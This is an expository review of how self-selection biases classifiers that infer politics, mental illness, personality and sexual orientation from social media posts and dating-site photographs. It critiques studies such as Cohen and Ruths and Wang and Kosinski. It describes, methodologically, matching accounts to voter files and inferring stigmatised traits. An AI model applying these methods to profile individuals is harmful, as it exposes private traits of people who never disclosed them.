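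Researchers can get people's age and party from voter records instead of relying on them to state these online. *Using Administrative Records and Survey Data to Construct Samples of Tweeters* (Hughes, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) evaluates a panel built this way, and *DomainDemo* (Yang, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in detail. The researchers started with 290 million accounts that had posted between January 2014 and March 2017, and searched them for the full name of each person in a national file of registered voters. If fewer than ten accounts had that name, they checked the accounts' stated locations. They accepted a match only when the stated city or state contained exactly one account and one voter with that name. This produced a panel of more than 1.5 million people.

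The voter file supplied each person's age and gender, and a commercial firm's estimate of their party, so users did not have to disclose these traits online. To be included, users had to disclose a real name and a place, be registered to vote, and have a fairly uncommon name.

Hughes and colleagues compared the panel with Twitter users from a Pew survey who said they were registered to vote. According to Yang and colleagues, the panel had a larger share of white users and smaller shares of Hispanic and Asian users, and was slightly younger and more female. The rule about names may explain part of the ethnic difference, since it excludes more people in groups where many share the same names. The two samples behaved similarly on Twitter, especially in how much they posted. This suggests that people who post under a real name do not post much more or less than other registered voters on the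 platform. The correct demographic figures are in the corrected version of the article, where Hughes and colleagues replaced a table with misaligned columns.

Brown, Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation*, repeated the matching with tweets from 2022 and obtained nearly 1 million matched accounts. They compared these users with a survey of Twitter users and a survey of the voting population, which can show where differences arise.

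| | Voting population (2020 election survey) | Twitter users (Pew, 2021) | Matched Twitter users (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 48.4 | 39.1 | 41.9 |
| Women | 51.6% | 47.1% | 37.8% |
| White | 65.8% | 66.3% | 66.2% |
| Democrats | 35.4% | 41.3% | 47.3% |

The share of women is 14 percentage points lower among the matched users than in the voting population. About a third of this gap appears between the population and Twitter users, and the rest appears when the researchers keep only the Twitter users who tweet, state a name and place, and can be matched. Each of these two steps adds about 6 points to the Democratic share. Twitter users are younger than the population, but matched users are older than Twitter users in general. The white share hardly changes.

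The party figures need some caution because the surveys asked people about their party, while Brown and colleagues took it from voter registration or estimated it. The Pew estimate for women has a standard error of 2.5 points, but the shortage of women among the matched users is too large to be chance. The earlier panel had a small surplus of women. Two panels built by nearly the same method can thus be wrong in different directions, so researchers cannot apply a correction from one to the other.

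Much less is known about the disclosure of stigmatised traits. Voter files record party in many states, but no comparable public register exists for depression or sexual orientation, and people who hide such a trait on their profile may also hide it from an interviewer. Surveys lose more people when they also ask for an account name. *Sociodemographics and Transdiagnostic Mental Health Symptoms in SOCIAL* surveyed 1,123 people about their mental health and asked for their Twitter names. About 52 percent gave a valid name and 31 percent gave an invalid one, and those who gave a valid name differed demographically from those who did not. People are also reluctant to share their accounts in surveys on other subjects and in other countries. During Brazil's 2022 election, *A multilevel network approach to revealing patterns of online political selective exposure* obtained verified accounts from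 271 of 1,018 people surveyed.

Comparing social-network users with non-users does not show how people who announce a diagnosis differ from others with the same diagnosis. A researcher who collects data by searching for these announcements therefore has little to compare the people who made them with.

### Similar averages, different predictions

Surveys of who has an account, posts or discloses a trait compare group averages, but the odds formula requires the chance of entering the dataset for each combination of feature and trait. Suppose a survey covers 100 people who post and 100 who do not, and each group contains 50 Democrats and 40 people with glasses. Of the 40 people with glasses, 30 are Democrats in the group that posts and 20 are Democrats in the group that does not. A comparison of averages would show no difference between the groups, but glasses would predict party with an AUC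 of 0.70 among people who post and 0.50 among people who do not.

A given feature can predict party equally well among people who post and people who don't, even if those who post are younger and more Democratic. The large demographic gaps on Twitter and the small personality differences in Italy therefore do not show whether a model trained on Twitter or Facebook users will work on other people.

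*Comparing covariation among vaccine hesitancy and broader beliefs* goes beyond averages by testing whether beliefs that occur together in survey answers also occur together in tweets. In one version of the comparison, accounts scored 1 for a topic if they had tweeted about it and 0 otherwise, while survey respondents scored 1 if they chose the most extreme answers. This scoring treats people who do not tweet about a topic as if they had no strong view on it, although they may have one and keep it to themselves.

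To test a text-based model on people who never post, researchers have to use other writing, such as private messages or answers written for the study. A drop in accuracy could then come from the different kind of writing rather than the different people.

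## Testing text classifiers on people who did not label themselves

A transfer test is the most direct way to find out whether a text classifier works on people who never announced the trait it predicts. For example, a researcher might train a model on people who name their party in their profiles, then test it on a new group whose party the researcher learned another way.

A good transfer test produces three scores. The home score comes from training and testing on self-labelled people, using different individuals for each step. The transfer score comes from testing the same model on the new group. The local score comes from a model that is both trained and tested on the new group. Together they split the fall in accuracy into two parts:

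home − transfer = (home − local) + (local − transfer)

The first bracket measures how much harder the new group is to classify, even for a model trained on it. The second measures how much the model's score drops because it was trained on different people. If most of the loss is in the second bracket, better training data will help. If most of it is in the first, the model's original score was high because the self-labelled people were easy to classify, and retraining will not restore that score.

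Selection can lower a classifier's accuracy on a new group in two ways. It can change the link between words and trait that the model learns, and it can keep hard cases, such as people with mild opinions, out of the original test. Comparing the classifier with a model trained on the new group can help separate these effects, but the second model often has few people to learn from, which lowers its score and makes the new group look harder than it is. The groups may also differ in platform, period, topic or label quality, so selection may not explain all of the fall in accuracy.

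### Politicians, declared partisans and everyone else

By 2012, several research groups had reported telling Republicans from Democrats on Twitter with more than 90 percent accuracy, and in one case 95 percent. They had tested their methods on politicians, people listed in political directories and people who stated their politics in their profiles. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, asked how well the same methods would work on other users. Their criticism covered one of the earlier papers, which Ruths had co-written.

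They built three datasets, each with up to 1,000 recent tweets per user:

- **Politicians.** These were 397 state governors, US senators and representatives, whose party Cohen and Ruths took from official websites.
- **Declared users.** These were 1,837 people in the United States whose profiles contained "Republican", "Democrat", "conservative" or "liberal". Cohen and Ruths read the profiles to remove people who used the words without belonging, as in "Can't stand liberals!"
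- **Modest users.** These people discussed politics but did not label themselves.

The modest users were the hardest to label. Cohen and Ruths started with 10,000 American users whose profiles mentioned no party and no partisan hashtag. For each one, they looked for up to ten tweets with a politically neutral hashtag, one that politicians used often but that neither party used much more than the other. Searching for partisan hashtags would have found political tweets more easily, but it would also have filled the dataset with people who were easy to classify. For each of 1,500 users, five paid workers then read the tweets and chose Republican, Democrat or unknown. A user entered the dataset if at least three agreed on a party. The article's text gives the final number as 327, but its table lists 262, of whom 157 were Democrats.

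The main classifier was a support vector machine, a program that looks for the boundary best separating two classes. Its inputs included the words, phrases, hashtags and mentions whose use differed most between the parties, along with counts such as how often a person tweeted. A different program, which used every word, did about equally well, so the results do not depend on one choice of method.

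The table shows accuracy for each combination of groups. Scores on the diagonal come from training and testing on the same kind of user.

| | Politicians | Declared users | Modest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Politicians** | 91% | 72% | 66% |
| **Declared users** | 62% | 84% | 69% |
| **Modest users** | 54% | 57% | 68% |

The abstract gives the result for modest users as "barely 65%", slightly below the 68 percent in the table. Either figure is poor, because a program that called everyone a Democrat would have been right about 60 percent of the modest users in the table. The equivalent figure for politicians is 51 percent. The classifier's advantage over such a program therefore fell from 40 percentage points for politicians to 8 for modest users.

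The off-diagonal scores are harder to interpret because the table does not show whether the rows or the columns are the training groups. If the rows are, as is usual, the model trained on politicians scored 66 percent on modest users. That is 25 points below its score on politicians but only 2 points below the 68 percent scored by the model trained on modest users, so nearly all of the drop comes from modest users being harder to classify. If the columns are the training groups, the model trained on politicians scored 54 percent on modest users, and 14 of the 37 points lost come from training on a different group.

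Cohen and Ruths concluded that classifiers "simply will not transfer", which fits the second reading much better. They also wrote that the politician model was only 11 percent accurate on modest users and that transferred models did worse than chance. The lowest score in their table is 54 percent, which contradicts both statements. A two-party classifier with 11 percent accuracy would also be very useful, because reversing its answers would make it 89 percent accurate.

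The gap in accuracy between politicians and modest users is 23 points on any reading of the table. Cohen and Ruths collected all three datasets in the same five days of May 2012, so time cannot explain it. The size of the training data probably explains little, since 397 politicians were enough for 91 percent accuracy. Topic matters more. Politicians used strongly partisan hashtags in 44 percent of their tweets, compared with 32 percent for declared users and 24 percent for modest users. The subjects Republicans and Democrats wrote about overlapped by 37 percent among politicians and 61 percent among modest users. Any program that relies on words will make more mistakes when there is less partisan language to go on.

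Labelling error may account for a few more points. If the workers had mislabelled one modest user in ten at random, a classifier that was actually right 72.5 percent of the time would have scored 68 percent. But the workers read some of the same tweets as the classifier. If a misleading tweet led both to the same wrong label, the classifier's error would have counted as a success, so bad labels could also have raised the score.

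Even the modest users were unusual. They made up about 3 percent of the 10,000 people Cohen and Ruths started with, and strangers could guess their party from ten tweets. Nobody labelled the others, many of whom may never have tweeted about politics. Classifiers would probably be even less accurate on them.

### Asking people for their politics

With a questionnaire, users report their own politics, so workers do not have to guess. Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, paid 3,938 American Twitter users to fill in a survey and give their account names. Most placed themselves on a seven-point scale from "very conservative" to "very liberal". The other 399 chose "apathetic" or "other", and the analysis left them out. The respondents had chosen to join a survey panel, but they did not have to say anything about politics in public.

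For comparison, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues built a dataset with a proxy label, as is usual. They chose four well-known liberal politicians and four conservative ones, and took 13,651 users who followed all four on one side and none on the other. They downloaded both groups' tweets at about the same time, in August 2016.

They then trained models to separate the two sides, using either 234 political words or 500 clusters of words with related meanings. The table gives the AUC on each group for models trained on that group and for models trained on the followers of politicians.

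| People in the test | Political words: same group | Political words: followers | Word clusters: same group | Word clusters: followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of politicians | 0.972 | – | 0.891 | – |
| Very conservative or very liberal | 0.785 | 0.766 | 0.785 | 0.708 |
| Conservative or liberal | 0.679 | 0.677 | 0.662 | 0.627 |
| Moderately conservative or liberal | 0.590 | 0.625 | 0.581 | 0.571 |

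Using political words, the model trained on followers scored 0.972 on followers but 0.766 on survey respondents with strong views. A model trained on such respondents reached only 0.785, so about nine tenths of the drop comes from the respondents being harder to classify. For moderates, the model trained on followers did better than the one trained on survey respondents. It had over ten times as many people in its training data, which may have made up for their coming from a different group.

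The word clusters transferred less well. For respondents with strong views, training on followers accounted for 0.077 of the total fall of 0.183. A plausible reason is that explicitly political words tend to indicate the same side whoever uses them, while the other interests that distinguish committed liberals from committed conservatives may not distinguish ordinary liberals from ordinary conservatives.

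A model that learned political words from moderate respondents had an AUC of 0.590 on other moderates, only a little better than guessing. The same approach scored 0.891 on followers of politicians, who are easier to classify, so testing only on followers would have made the classifier look good.

The graded scale also helps separate the effect of mild opinions from the effect of public commitment. The AUC for political words is 0.382 lower for the moderate respondents than for the followers. About half of that drop (0.187) occurs between the followers and respondents who called themselves very conservative or very liberal. These respondents also had strong views, but had not entered the dataset by following a list of politicians. The other half (0.195) occurs between these respondents and the moderate ones.

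This division is rough because nobody asked the followers how strong their views were. The followers also supplied more text, about 1,870 tweets per person compared with 1,230 for the respondents. But their tweets were clearly more political. Political words made up 2.6 percent of what conservative followers wrote and 3.0 percent of what liberal followers wrote. The figure was less than 0.8 percent among respondents at either end of the scale and less than 0.4 percent among those in the middle.

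Most earlier studies had also left out the middle of the scale. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues used all seven categories, and their best model placed respondents correctly 27.6 percent of the time, compared with 19.6 percent for a simple baseline. Many of its errors were off by only one category.

### Newer models, similar test users

Party prediction has since improved a good deal, at least on people who show their party. In *Party Prediction for Twitter*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) compared dozens of methods on the same American users from around the 2020 election. The best method, a language model adapted to political news and then trained further on tweets, was right 97.8 percent of the time. A much simpler method, which passes party labels along a network of retweets, reached 97.2 percent.

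They also repeated the test of training on politicians and predicting the party of the public. The result depended heavily on the input:

| Input | Trained on politicians, tested on the public | Trained and tested on the public |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts followed | 96.5% | 97.5% |
| Retweets | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| Hashtags | 82.1% | 92.6% |
| Quoted tweets | 67.8% | 96.7% |
| Mentions | 58.2% | 92.0% |

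The local scores are high, so the losses here come from the training group rather than from harder test users. Pelrine and colleagues suggest that politicians often quote opponents to rebut them. If members of the public mostly quote people they agree with, a model trained on politicians would misclassify the people who post those quotes. People rarely retweet or follow accounts to argue, which may be why retweets and follows transferred so well as inputs.

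Pelrine and colleagues took these results to suggest that classifiers lose less accuracy in transfer than Cohen and Ruths had found. But every member of their "public" had tweeted about the election and had a word such as "republican", "trump", "liberal" or "biden" in their profile. These people resemble the declared users of 2012, and the study has no group equivalent to the modest users.

Two comparisons in the study suggest that selecting users this way affects measured accuracy. The main test included only the 655 users who had engaged in every type of activity that any of the methods needed. When Pelrine and colleagues dropped this requirement, accuracy nearly always fell. For the word-based method of Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues, it fell from 92.4 to 84.7 percent. A method that Pablo Barberá published in 2015, which uses only the political accounts a person follows, was 96.4 percent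 accurate on the 655 users. In Barberá's own test, it was 78 percent accurate on about 42,000 users with party registration records, who did not have to mention a party on Twitter. Selection may not explain the whole difference of 18 points, because the two tests are years apart and some people vote differently from how they are registered.

Large language models can guess a person's party without being trained on labelled profiles. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave posts to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and to a smaller open model, and asked which party each writer was closer to. There was no training step for self-selected profiles to distort, but the models had already learned from large collections of text whose contents are not public, and the people in the test were still self-selected.

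One group was 3,511 Debate.org users who had stated a party in their profiles. The other was 1,992 Reddit users who had commented in a conservative or a Democratic forum and whose comments there had received, on average, at least as many upvotes as downvotes. Lee and colleagues removed comments from those two forums before the test. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of each party's supporters that the model correctly identifies. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

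GPT-4o scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit when given posts on subjects other than politics, and 0.750 and 0.829 when given political posts. These results show that a model can often infer the party of committed partisans from what they write about science, religion or health, but not that it can do so for people who avoid political forums. Lee and colleagues found that the model did better on subjects that attracted more of the people who also debated politics (a correlation of 0.63 on Debate.org). Those subjects also tended to be closer to politics in content, so the correlation could be due to the people, the topic or both. Lee and colleagues caution that the users they studied are more willing than average to reveal their politics and may not represent the wider population.

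Current language models are far more capable than GPT-4o and may well score higher on both datasets. But testing them on the same users would not show how much of their accuracy depends on those users' willingness to disclose their party.

### Diagnoses that people announce

In mental health research, the label often comes from a single sentence in which a user reports a diagnosis. Researchers search public posts for such sentences, discard jokes, quotations and other false matches, and label the remaining users as having the condition. Coppersmith and colleagues used this approach on Twitter in 2014, and it spread quickly because it produces large datasets at little cost and without contacting patients.

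*AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes a widely used Reddit dataset of more than 9,000 users who reported a diagnosis of depression and about 107,000 comparison users. The comparison users were similarly active but came from forums unrelated to mental health. This makes the two groups easier to tell apart than depressed and non-depressed people in general, because the depression group contains only depressed people who talk about their diagnosis, and the comparison group leaves out many people who discuss mental health without having a diagnosis. Some comparison users will also have depression and not mention it.

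In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) tested such labels for schizophrenia against real diagnoses. The team, which included psychiatrists, built three datasets from Twitter using the methods of earlier studies and compared them with data from patients in treatment at a large health-care organisation.

| How people entered the dataset | People labelled as having schizophrenia | Comparison users |
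|---|---|---|
| Followed a schizophrenia support organisation | 861 | 539 |
| Announced a diagnosis | 412 | 345 |
| Announced a diagnosis that clinicians judged genuine | 153 | 107 |
| Received a clinical diagnosis | 88 | 55 |

The three models trained on Twitter users all did well on other people from their own dataset but poorly on the patients. The model trained on followers of the support organisation did worst, and the one trained on announcements that clinicians had checked did best, but all three did significantly worse than a model trained on patients. That model shows that the patients could be classified, so a substantial part of the drop in performance must come from training on the wrong data.

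The ranking of the three models suggests that labelling error is one cause. Followers of a support organisation include relatives, clinicians and charities, yet the method labels all of them as having schizophrenia. Announcements are better evidence but still doubtful. Two clinicians read the announcements of 635 people together with the surrounding tweets and accepted only 153 as clearly genuine. The model trained on the cleanest labels transferred best even though its dataset was the smallest of the three, so a shortage of data cannot explain the ranking.

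Clean labels did not close the gap, however, and selection is a likely reason. People who disclose schizophrenia publicly may write differently from patients who tell only their doctors. The comparison group could add to the problem, because Ernala and colleagues excluded anyone who had mentioned schizophrenia from it. Unless researchers also remove all talk of the illness from the inputs, a model can do well on data collected the same way as its training data by detecting people who discuss schizophrenia, and will then miss patients who don't.

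The three proxy datasets came from Twitter, while the study as a whole used both Twitter and Facebook, and the patients' data included material that was not public. The patients averaged about 112,000 posts each, compared with roughly 4,300 for the people whose announcements the clinicians accepted. Some of the loss may therefore come from differences in the kind and amount of writing. The patients were also a selected group, since they were in treatment and had agreed to share their data.

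In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) found that models performed substantially worse when moved from one platform to another, even when both datasets used proxy labels. They also found confounding factors that can make a model look better than it is on its home dataset. Disclosure alone cannot explain a drop between platforms, because people write differently on Reddit and Twitter and the two sites attract different users. But the drop does mean that good performance on one site is not enough to show that a model has learned general signs of depression.

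Labelling errors also arise because depression can come and go, while a single announcement usually labels everything a person posted over months or years. A post from a healthy year may therefore count as an example of depressed writing, which would weaken a model even if every announcement were true and everyone with depression made one. *Then and Now* (2022) points out that earlier work had not examined how labelling posts this way affects what a model learns.

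Two papers from 2026 help separate the effects of topic and labels from the effect of how people were selected, although neither repeats the test on diagnosed patients. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) studied people who had reported having ADHD or autism. Its classifier was trained only on sentences that expressed symptoms of depression, and it had an F1 score of about 0.9 on test sentences from the same dataset. When the researchers applied it to everyday tweets, it labelled unrelated posts, such as sports banter, as symptoms with high confidence. These errors came from topic, because the training data contained no ordinary conversation. The evidence is limited, since one person checked the results on 150 tweets, but testing on the original dataset could not have revealed this kind of error.

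The other paper, *WPG-MoE* (2026), presents a system for detecting depression and sorts its test users by the kind of evidence in their posts. It separates people who state that they have depression from those whose posts show it in other ways. Annotators sorting the users found one whom the original dataset had marked as not reporting a diagnosis, but who had written about receiving one two days earlier. Reporting accuracy separately for each group is an easy substitute for a transfer test. It shows whether a model depends on open statements, but it cannot include people whom the collectors never found. Researchers need [labels from medical records or recruited participants] to include them.

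### Personality types on display

Personality research on Reddit shows that selection can be strong when a label requires special knowledge. The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator sorts people into 16 types using four two-way distinctions, such as introverted or extroverted. Many psychologists doubt its validity, but it has a large following online. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* took its labels from users who displayed a type next to their names or reported test results. These users differ greatly from the US population estimates that the thesis uses for comparison.

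| | Reddit users who displayed a type | US population |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted | 78% | 51% |
| Intuitive (as opposed to "sensing") | 87% | 27% |
| Thinking (as opposed to "feeling") | 64% | 40% |
| Perceiving (as opposed to "judging") | 58% | 46% |

If the labels and the population estimates are correct, "intuitive" people were about 19 times as likely to enter the dataset as "sensing" people. A program that called everyone intuitive would be right 87 percent of the time on this dataset but only 27 percent in the general population. Some of the difference comes from who uses Reddit, and some from people who assign themselves a type after reading a flattering description.

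The thesis reports F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.82 for the four distinctions. These scores weight both sides of each distinction equally, so a model that always chose the more common side would not reach them. But the dataset probably contains few people near the middle of each scale because, as the thesis points out, people with pronounced traits are more likely to identify with a type. The collection process also removed users who displayed different types in different places or left one of the four letters open. Removing them makes the labels more reliable but the test easier.

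The results for the Big Five traits, which are graded rather than divided into types, are consistent with this. About 1,600 users had reported Big Five scores, and the models' predictions correlated with those scores at only about 0.2 to 0.4. The comparison is not a clean test of the missing middle, because fewer people had Big Five scores and they had taken a dozen different tests. These users were also a selected group, with an average score at about the 63rd percentile for openness and the 37th for extraversion.

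Labels can also be wrong. *Who Are You Behind the Screen?* (2025) cites a project that re-examined self-assigned Myers-Briggs types and judged about 30 percent of them wrong. Random labelling errors would normally lower a model's measured accuracy, while the absence of average people would raise it. These effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible score does not show that either problem is small.

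A model could also be less accurate on other people if it relies on signs of age or gender. In the Reddit data, programs identified gender with more than 90 percent accuracy, far more easily than any Big Five trait. Women's agreeableness scores averaged about the 44th percentile, and men's about the 39th. A model could therefore predict agreeableness partly by recognising women's writing, which would not help in a group made up only of women.

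One experiment in the thesis resembles a transfer test. It trained models on users with only a Myers-Briggs type, used people with both kinds of label to convert the output into Big Five scores, and then tested these predictions on other users. They agreed with the reported scores well enough to suggest that the models had learned something about personality and not just about how people choose a type. But everyone in the experiment used Reddit, knew about personality tests and had published a result. To learn whether the models work on other Reddit users, researchers would have to give a personality test to users who had never displayed a type.

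## Dating-site photographs and the prediction of sexual orientation

People choose which profile photograph to upload, whether to wear glasses in it and how to hold the camera, and on a dating site they have good reason to choose carefully. The best-known attempt to infer a private trait from such pictures is *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation* (2018), by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski. They reported that a computer model could tell gay from heterosexual people much better than human judges could, and suggested that hormones before birth had shaped some of the facial differences it used. Critics have argued that the model detected how users of one dating site groomed and photographed themselves.

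### From 75,223 profiles to 14,776 people

Wang and Kosinski collected photographs from the public profiles of 75,223 people on a US dating site and labelled each person by the gender of the partner they were looking for. They kept only white users and only photographs that clearly showed a single face looking roughly towards the camera. They also removed some users at random, so that the gay and heterosexual groups were equal in size and similar in age. The final dataset had 35,326 photographs of 14,776 people, about a fifth of the original 75,223.

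Gay people appear in this dataset as gay only if they were looking for a partner on this site, showed their face, and let strangers see which gender they wanted. Those who did not want to be seen there are missing. Anyone who was attracted to their own gender but publicly looked for the other has the wrong label.

Wang and Kosinski used VGG-Face, a program that other researchers had trained to recognise 2,622 celebrities, to turn each face into 4,096 numbers. They condensed these to 500 and used logistic regression to estimate the probability that the person was gay. They built separate models for men and women and tested them on people left out of training. With one photograph per person, the AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five, it rose to 0.91 and 0.83.

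Because half the people in the data were gay, Wang and Kosinski also simulated a more realistic group of 1,000 men, 7 percent of whom were gay. They drew the men from those with at least five photographs. Of the 100 men the model ranked as most likely to be gay, 47 were, so 23 of the group's 70 gay men fell outside the top 100. Of the ten men it ranked highest, nine were gay.

Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, objected that gay people are a small minority and that the study gave no indication that most people flagged in the general population would be gay. The simulation supports this objection for the top 100 men but not for the top ten. However, the simulation corrected only the base rate. All 70 gay men had disclosed their orientation on the same site and posted at least five usable photographs, so the precision could be much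 lower for gay men who had done neither.

### The authors' checks for selection

Wang and Kosinski recognised that dating-site photographs might be unusually revealing of sexual orientation, and offered two pieces of evidence that theirs were not. One came from human judges, who looked at pairs of photographs from the dataset and guessed which person was gay. Their AUC was 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women, no better than people in earlier studies. If the photographs had been full of obvious signals, the judges should have done better.

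Many of the earlier studies had also used photographs from dating sites, which weakens this comparison. Similar scores would show only that these pictures were about as revealing as other dating-site pictures. A model may also use cues that people overlook, such as background brightness, so a photograph can seem unremarkable to a human judge and still contain a lot of information that helps the model predict sexual orientation.

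The other check used photographs of about 900 white men on Facebook who said they were interested in men and had "liked" at least two gay-themed pages, such as "I love being gay". When these men were paired with heterosexual men from the dating site, the model, trained only on dating-site photographs, rated the Facebook user as more likely to be gay in about 74 percent of pairs. Wang and Kosinski took this as evidence that the model's accuracy did not depend on dating photographs.

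The study had no group of heterosexual Facebook users, however, so nobody knows how the model would have scored them. If it gave higher scores to Facebook photographs in general, it would have separated the two groups even without detecting anything about orientation. The gay men were also very open about their orientation. They had stated their interest in men and liked pages that advertised it, so they may well have signalled it in their photographs too.

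Wang and Kosinski themselves raised the more basic problem that people whose appearance makes their orientation easy to recognise may be more likely to come out, which the study could not test. If this is true, disclosure is a collider, meaning that both appearance and orientation affect it, and sampling only gay people who have disclosed makes appearance look more informative than it is. Neither check addresses this problem, because every gay person in both had disclosed their orientation.

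### Makeup, glasses and camera angle

*Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, a January 2018 essay by Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell of Google and the Princeton psychologist Todorov, proposed a different explanation for the model's success. It started from the average faces that Wang and Kosinski had made by blending many photographs. The average heterosexual woman seemed to wear eyeshadow, while the average lesbian did not. Glasses were visible on the gay faces but not on the heterosexual ones, and the average heterosexual man had more facial hair and darker skin than the average gay man.

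A survey of 8,000 Americans used 77 yes-or-no questions about appearance, habits and orientation to test whether these differences existed outside the dating site. Lesbians reported wearing much less eyeshadow than heterosexual women. Men and women attracted to their own gender were more likely to wear glasses and to like how they looked in them. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75 percent more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache, and 39 percent more likely to work outdoors.

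Wang and Kosinski suggested that hormones might explain the differences in facial hair and skin tone. The survey offers simpler explanations, such as fashion and sunlight. Among its respondents, men in their forties who were attracted to men had as much facial hair as other men, which is hard to explain by hormone exposure before birth.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then used the answers to guess which of two women was a lesbian. Using only the question about eyeshadow, their guesses were right for 63 percent of pairs. Adding six more questions, about makeup, lipstick, hair length, glasses and outdoor work, raised this to 70 percent. The model had reached 71 percent using a single photograph of each woman, though a photograph shows far more about appearance than seven answers do.

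The survey has an advantage over the photograph studies because respondents only had to state their orientation in a questionnaire, not on a public profile. It shows that differences in presentation are large enough to produce this level of accuracy, but not that the model relied on them. The essay gives no equivalent figure for men, for whom the model's AUC was 10 points higher.

Predictions from face shape are harder to explain by grooming. When Wang and Kosinski gave a model only the positions of points on the face, its AUC with five photographs was 0.85 for men and 0.70 for women. The facial outline alone gave 0.75 and 0.63, and they argued that people cannot easily change their outline. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied that the camera angle can change how the outline looks in a photograph. A photograph taken from below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and they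 suspected that heterosexual men hold the camera low and heterosexual women hold it high.

They also cited an early study in which people identified gay men from social media photographs with about 58 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 52 percent with Facebook pictures that the men's friends had posted. This suggests that a person's own choice of picture matters, although friends' pictures are not neutral either.

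### A dispute about photo quality

Psychologists had already argued about whether photographs from personal advertisements could support claims about faces. In *Inferences About Sexual Orientation* (2016), Cox, Devine and colleagues found that people could guess orientation from such photographs better than chance. But raters also judged the photographs of gay men and lesbians to be of higher quality than those of heterosexual people. When the researchers used only photographs of equal quality, the guesses were no longer significantly better than chance. They concluded that differences in quality could also explain the results of earlier studies.

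Rule, Johnson and Freeman (2016), in *Evidence for the Absence of Stimulus Quality Differences*, replied that Cox and colleagues had generalised from their own pictures. They asked online workers to rate the quality of 13 sets of photographs from their own research, of which 12 came from dating sites and one from Facebook. Eight sets showed no significant difference in quality, and in four of the other five the heterosexual people had the *better* photographs. Rule and colleagues then used a computer program to check the pictures in each of 61 studies and, after allowing for the number of comparisons, found significant differences in only four.

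The reply makes it unlikely that better photographs of gay people explain all the findings in the literature. Rule and colleagues also pointed out that Cox and colleagues had far fewer pictures left after matching them for quality, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

The reply is less reassuring about models than about human judges. Human judges benefit from a difference in photo quality only if they already associate it with one group, so it matters for them that the differences run in both directions. A model trained on one set of photographs can learn whichever direction that set has. In the most uneven of the 13 sets, heterosexual people's photographs averaged 4.45 on a seven-point quality scale and gay people's averaged 3.07. A model could use a gap of that size even if the average difference across all 13 sets were zero.

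### Leuner's replication

*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2018), a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, repeated the main tests on 20,910 new dating-site photographs. The dataset was not limited to one race or country. With one photograph per person, the AUC was 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women, compared with 0.81 and 0.71 in the original study.

The two studies therefore agree that prediction is possible but disagree about whose orientation is easier to predict. The outline of the face was among the most informative features in Wang and Kosinski's study but among the least informative in Leuner's, where the eyes worked best. If both models had relied mainly on the same biological differences, their results should have been more alike, although the samples' different mixes of races and ages may explain some of the disagreement.

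Leuner also shrank each photograph to 5 by 5 pixels, which removes the shape of the eyes, nose and jaw and leaves 25 patches of colour. A model that used only these colours still had an AUC of 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women, about the same as a model that used only the positions of facial features. Shrinking the photograph to a single pixel brought the result close to chance.

The colours could reflect makeup, skin tone, lighting or photo filters, but also which website a picture came from. Leuner's main source had too few gay users, so Leuner added one site for gay men and another for lesbians. These sites supplied about 90 percent of the gay men's photographs that Leuner downloaded and 93 percent of the lesbians'. All the heterosexual people's photographs came from the main site. If the sites compressed pictures differently, or attracted people from different countries, a model could score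 well by recognising the site. Leuner mentions compression as a possible explanation but did not test the model within a single site.

Other tests in the thesis looked at particular features of appearance:

- **Facial hair.** Of the heterosexual men, 57 percent had facial hair, compared with 44 percent of the gay men. When Leuner used equal numbers of men with and without it in each group, the AUC was about 0.67, almost unchanged. Facial hair was therefore not the main cue, though the test did not control for its length or style.
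- **Glasses.** Equalising glasses in the same way also gave an AUC of about 0.67 for men. This says little, because gay and heterosexual men in the dataset were equally likely to wear them. The difference was among women, 20 percent of lesbians against 4 percent of heterosexual women, and too few heterosexual women wore glasses for Leuner to run the test.
- **Camera angle.** The angle of the head was only weakly related to orientation, with correlations of 0.16 or less. This counts against the idea that selfie angle explains most of the result. However, Leuner had already removed photographs with steep angles, and looked at each direction of tilt separately.

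Agüera y Arcas and colleagues illustrated their essay with pairs of photographs of the same person, in which glasses, facial hair, makeup and camera angle varied. Leuner ran three models on these pairs, and each model gave both pictures of a person the same label. Leuner's thesis gives the probability of this happening by chance as 1 in 512, assuming that each label is an independent coin toss. But the pairs showed only three people, and the models had learned from the same data. A change of appearance can also shift a model's estimate substantially without changing the label. The result is too weak to support Leuner's conclusion that such changes do not affect the models.

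### Covering the face and blurring the picture

Dawei Wang (2022), who is not Kosinski's co-author, avoided the problem of mixing websites in the dissertation *Where Do We Come From?* by taking all the photographs from one US dating site. Wang followed the original procedure closely and matched each gay person with a heterosexual person of the same age and gender who had the same number of photographs. The final sample had 10,340 women and 5,124 men. The work also appeared as a journal article, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (Wang, 2022).

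Software first measured 12 features of each photograph, including facial expression, head angle and glasses. A model using only these features predicted sexual orientation with an AUC of 0.61 for women and 0.55 for men. Gay people of both genders were more likely to wear glasses and less likely to smile. In Leuner's average faces, however, the gay men smiled more than the heterosexual men. A cue that reverses between sites is unlikely to be a fixed property of gay men's faces, and a model that relies on it could fail on a different site.

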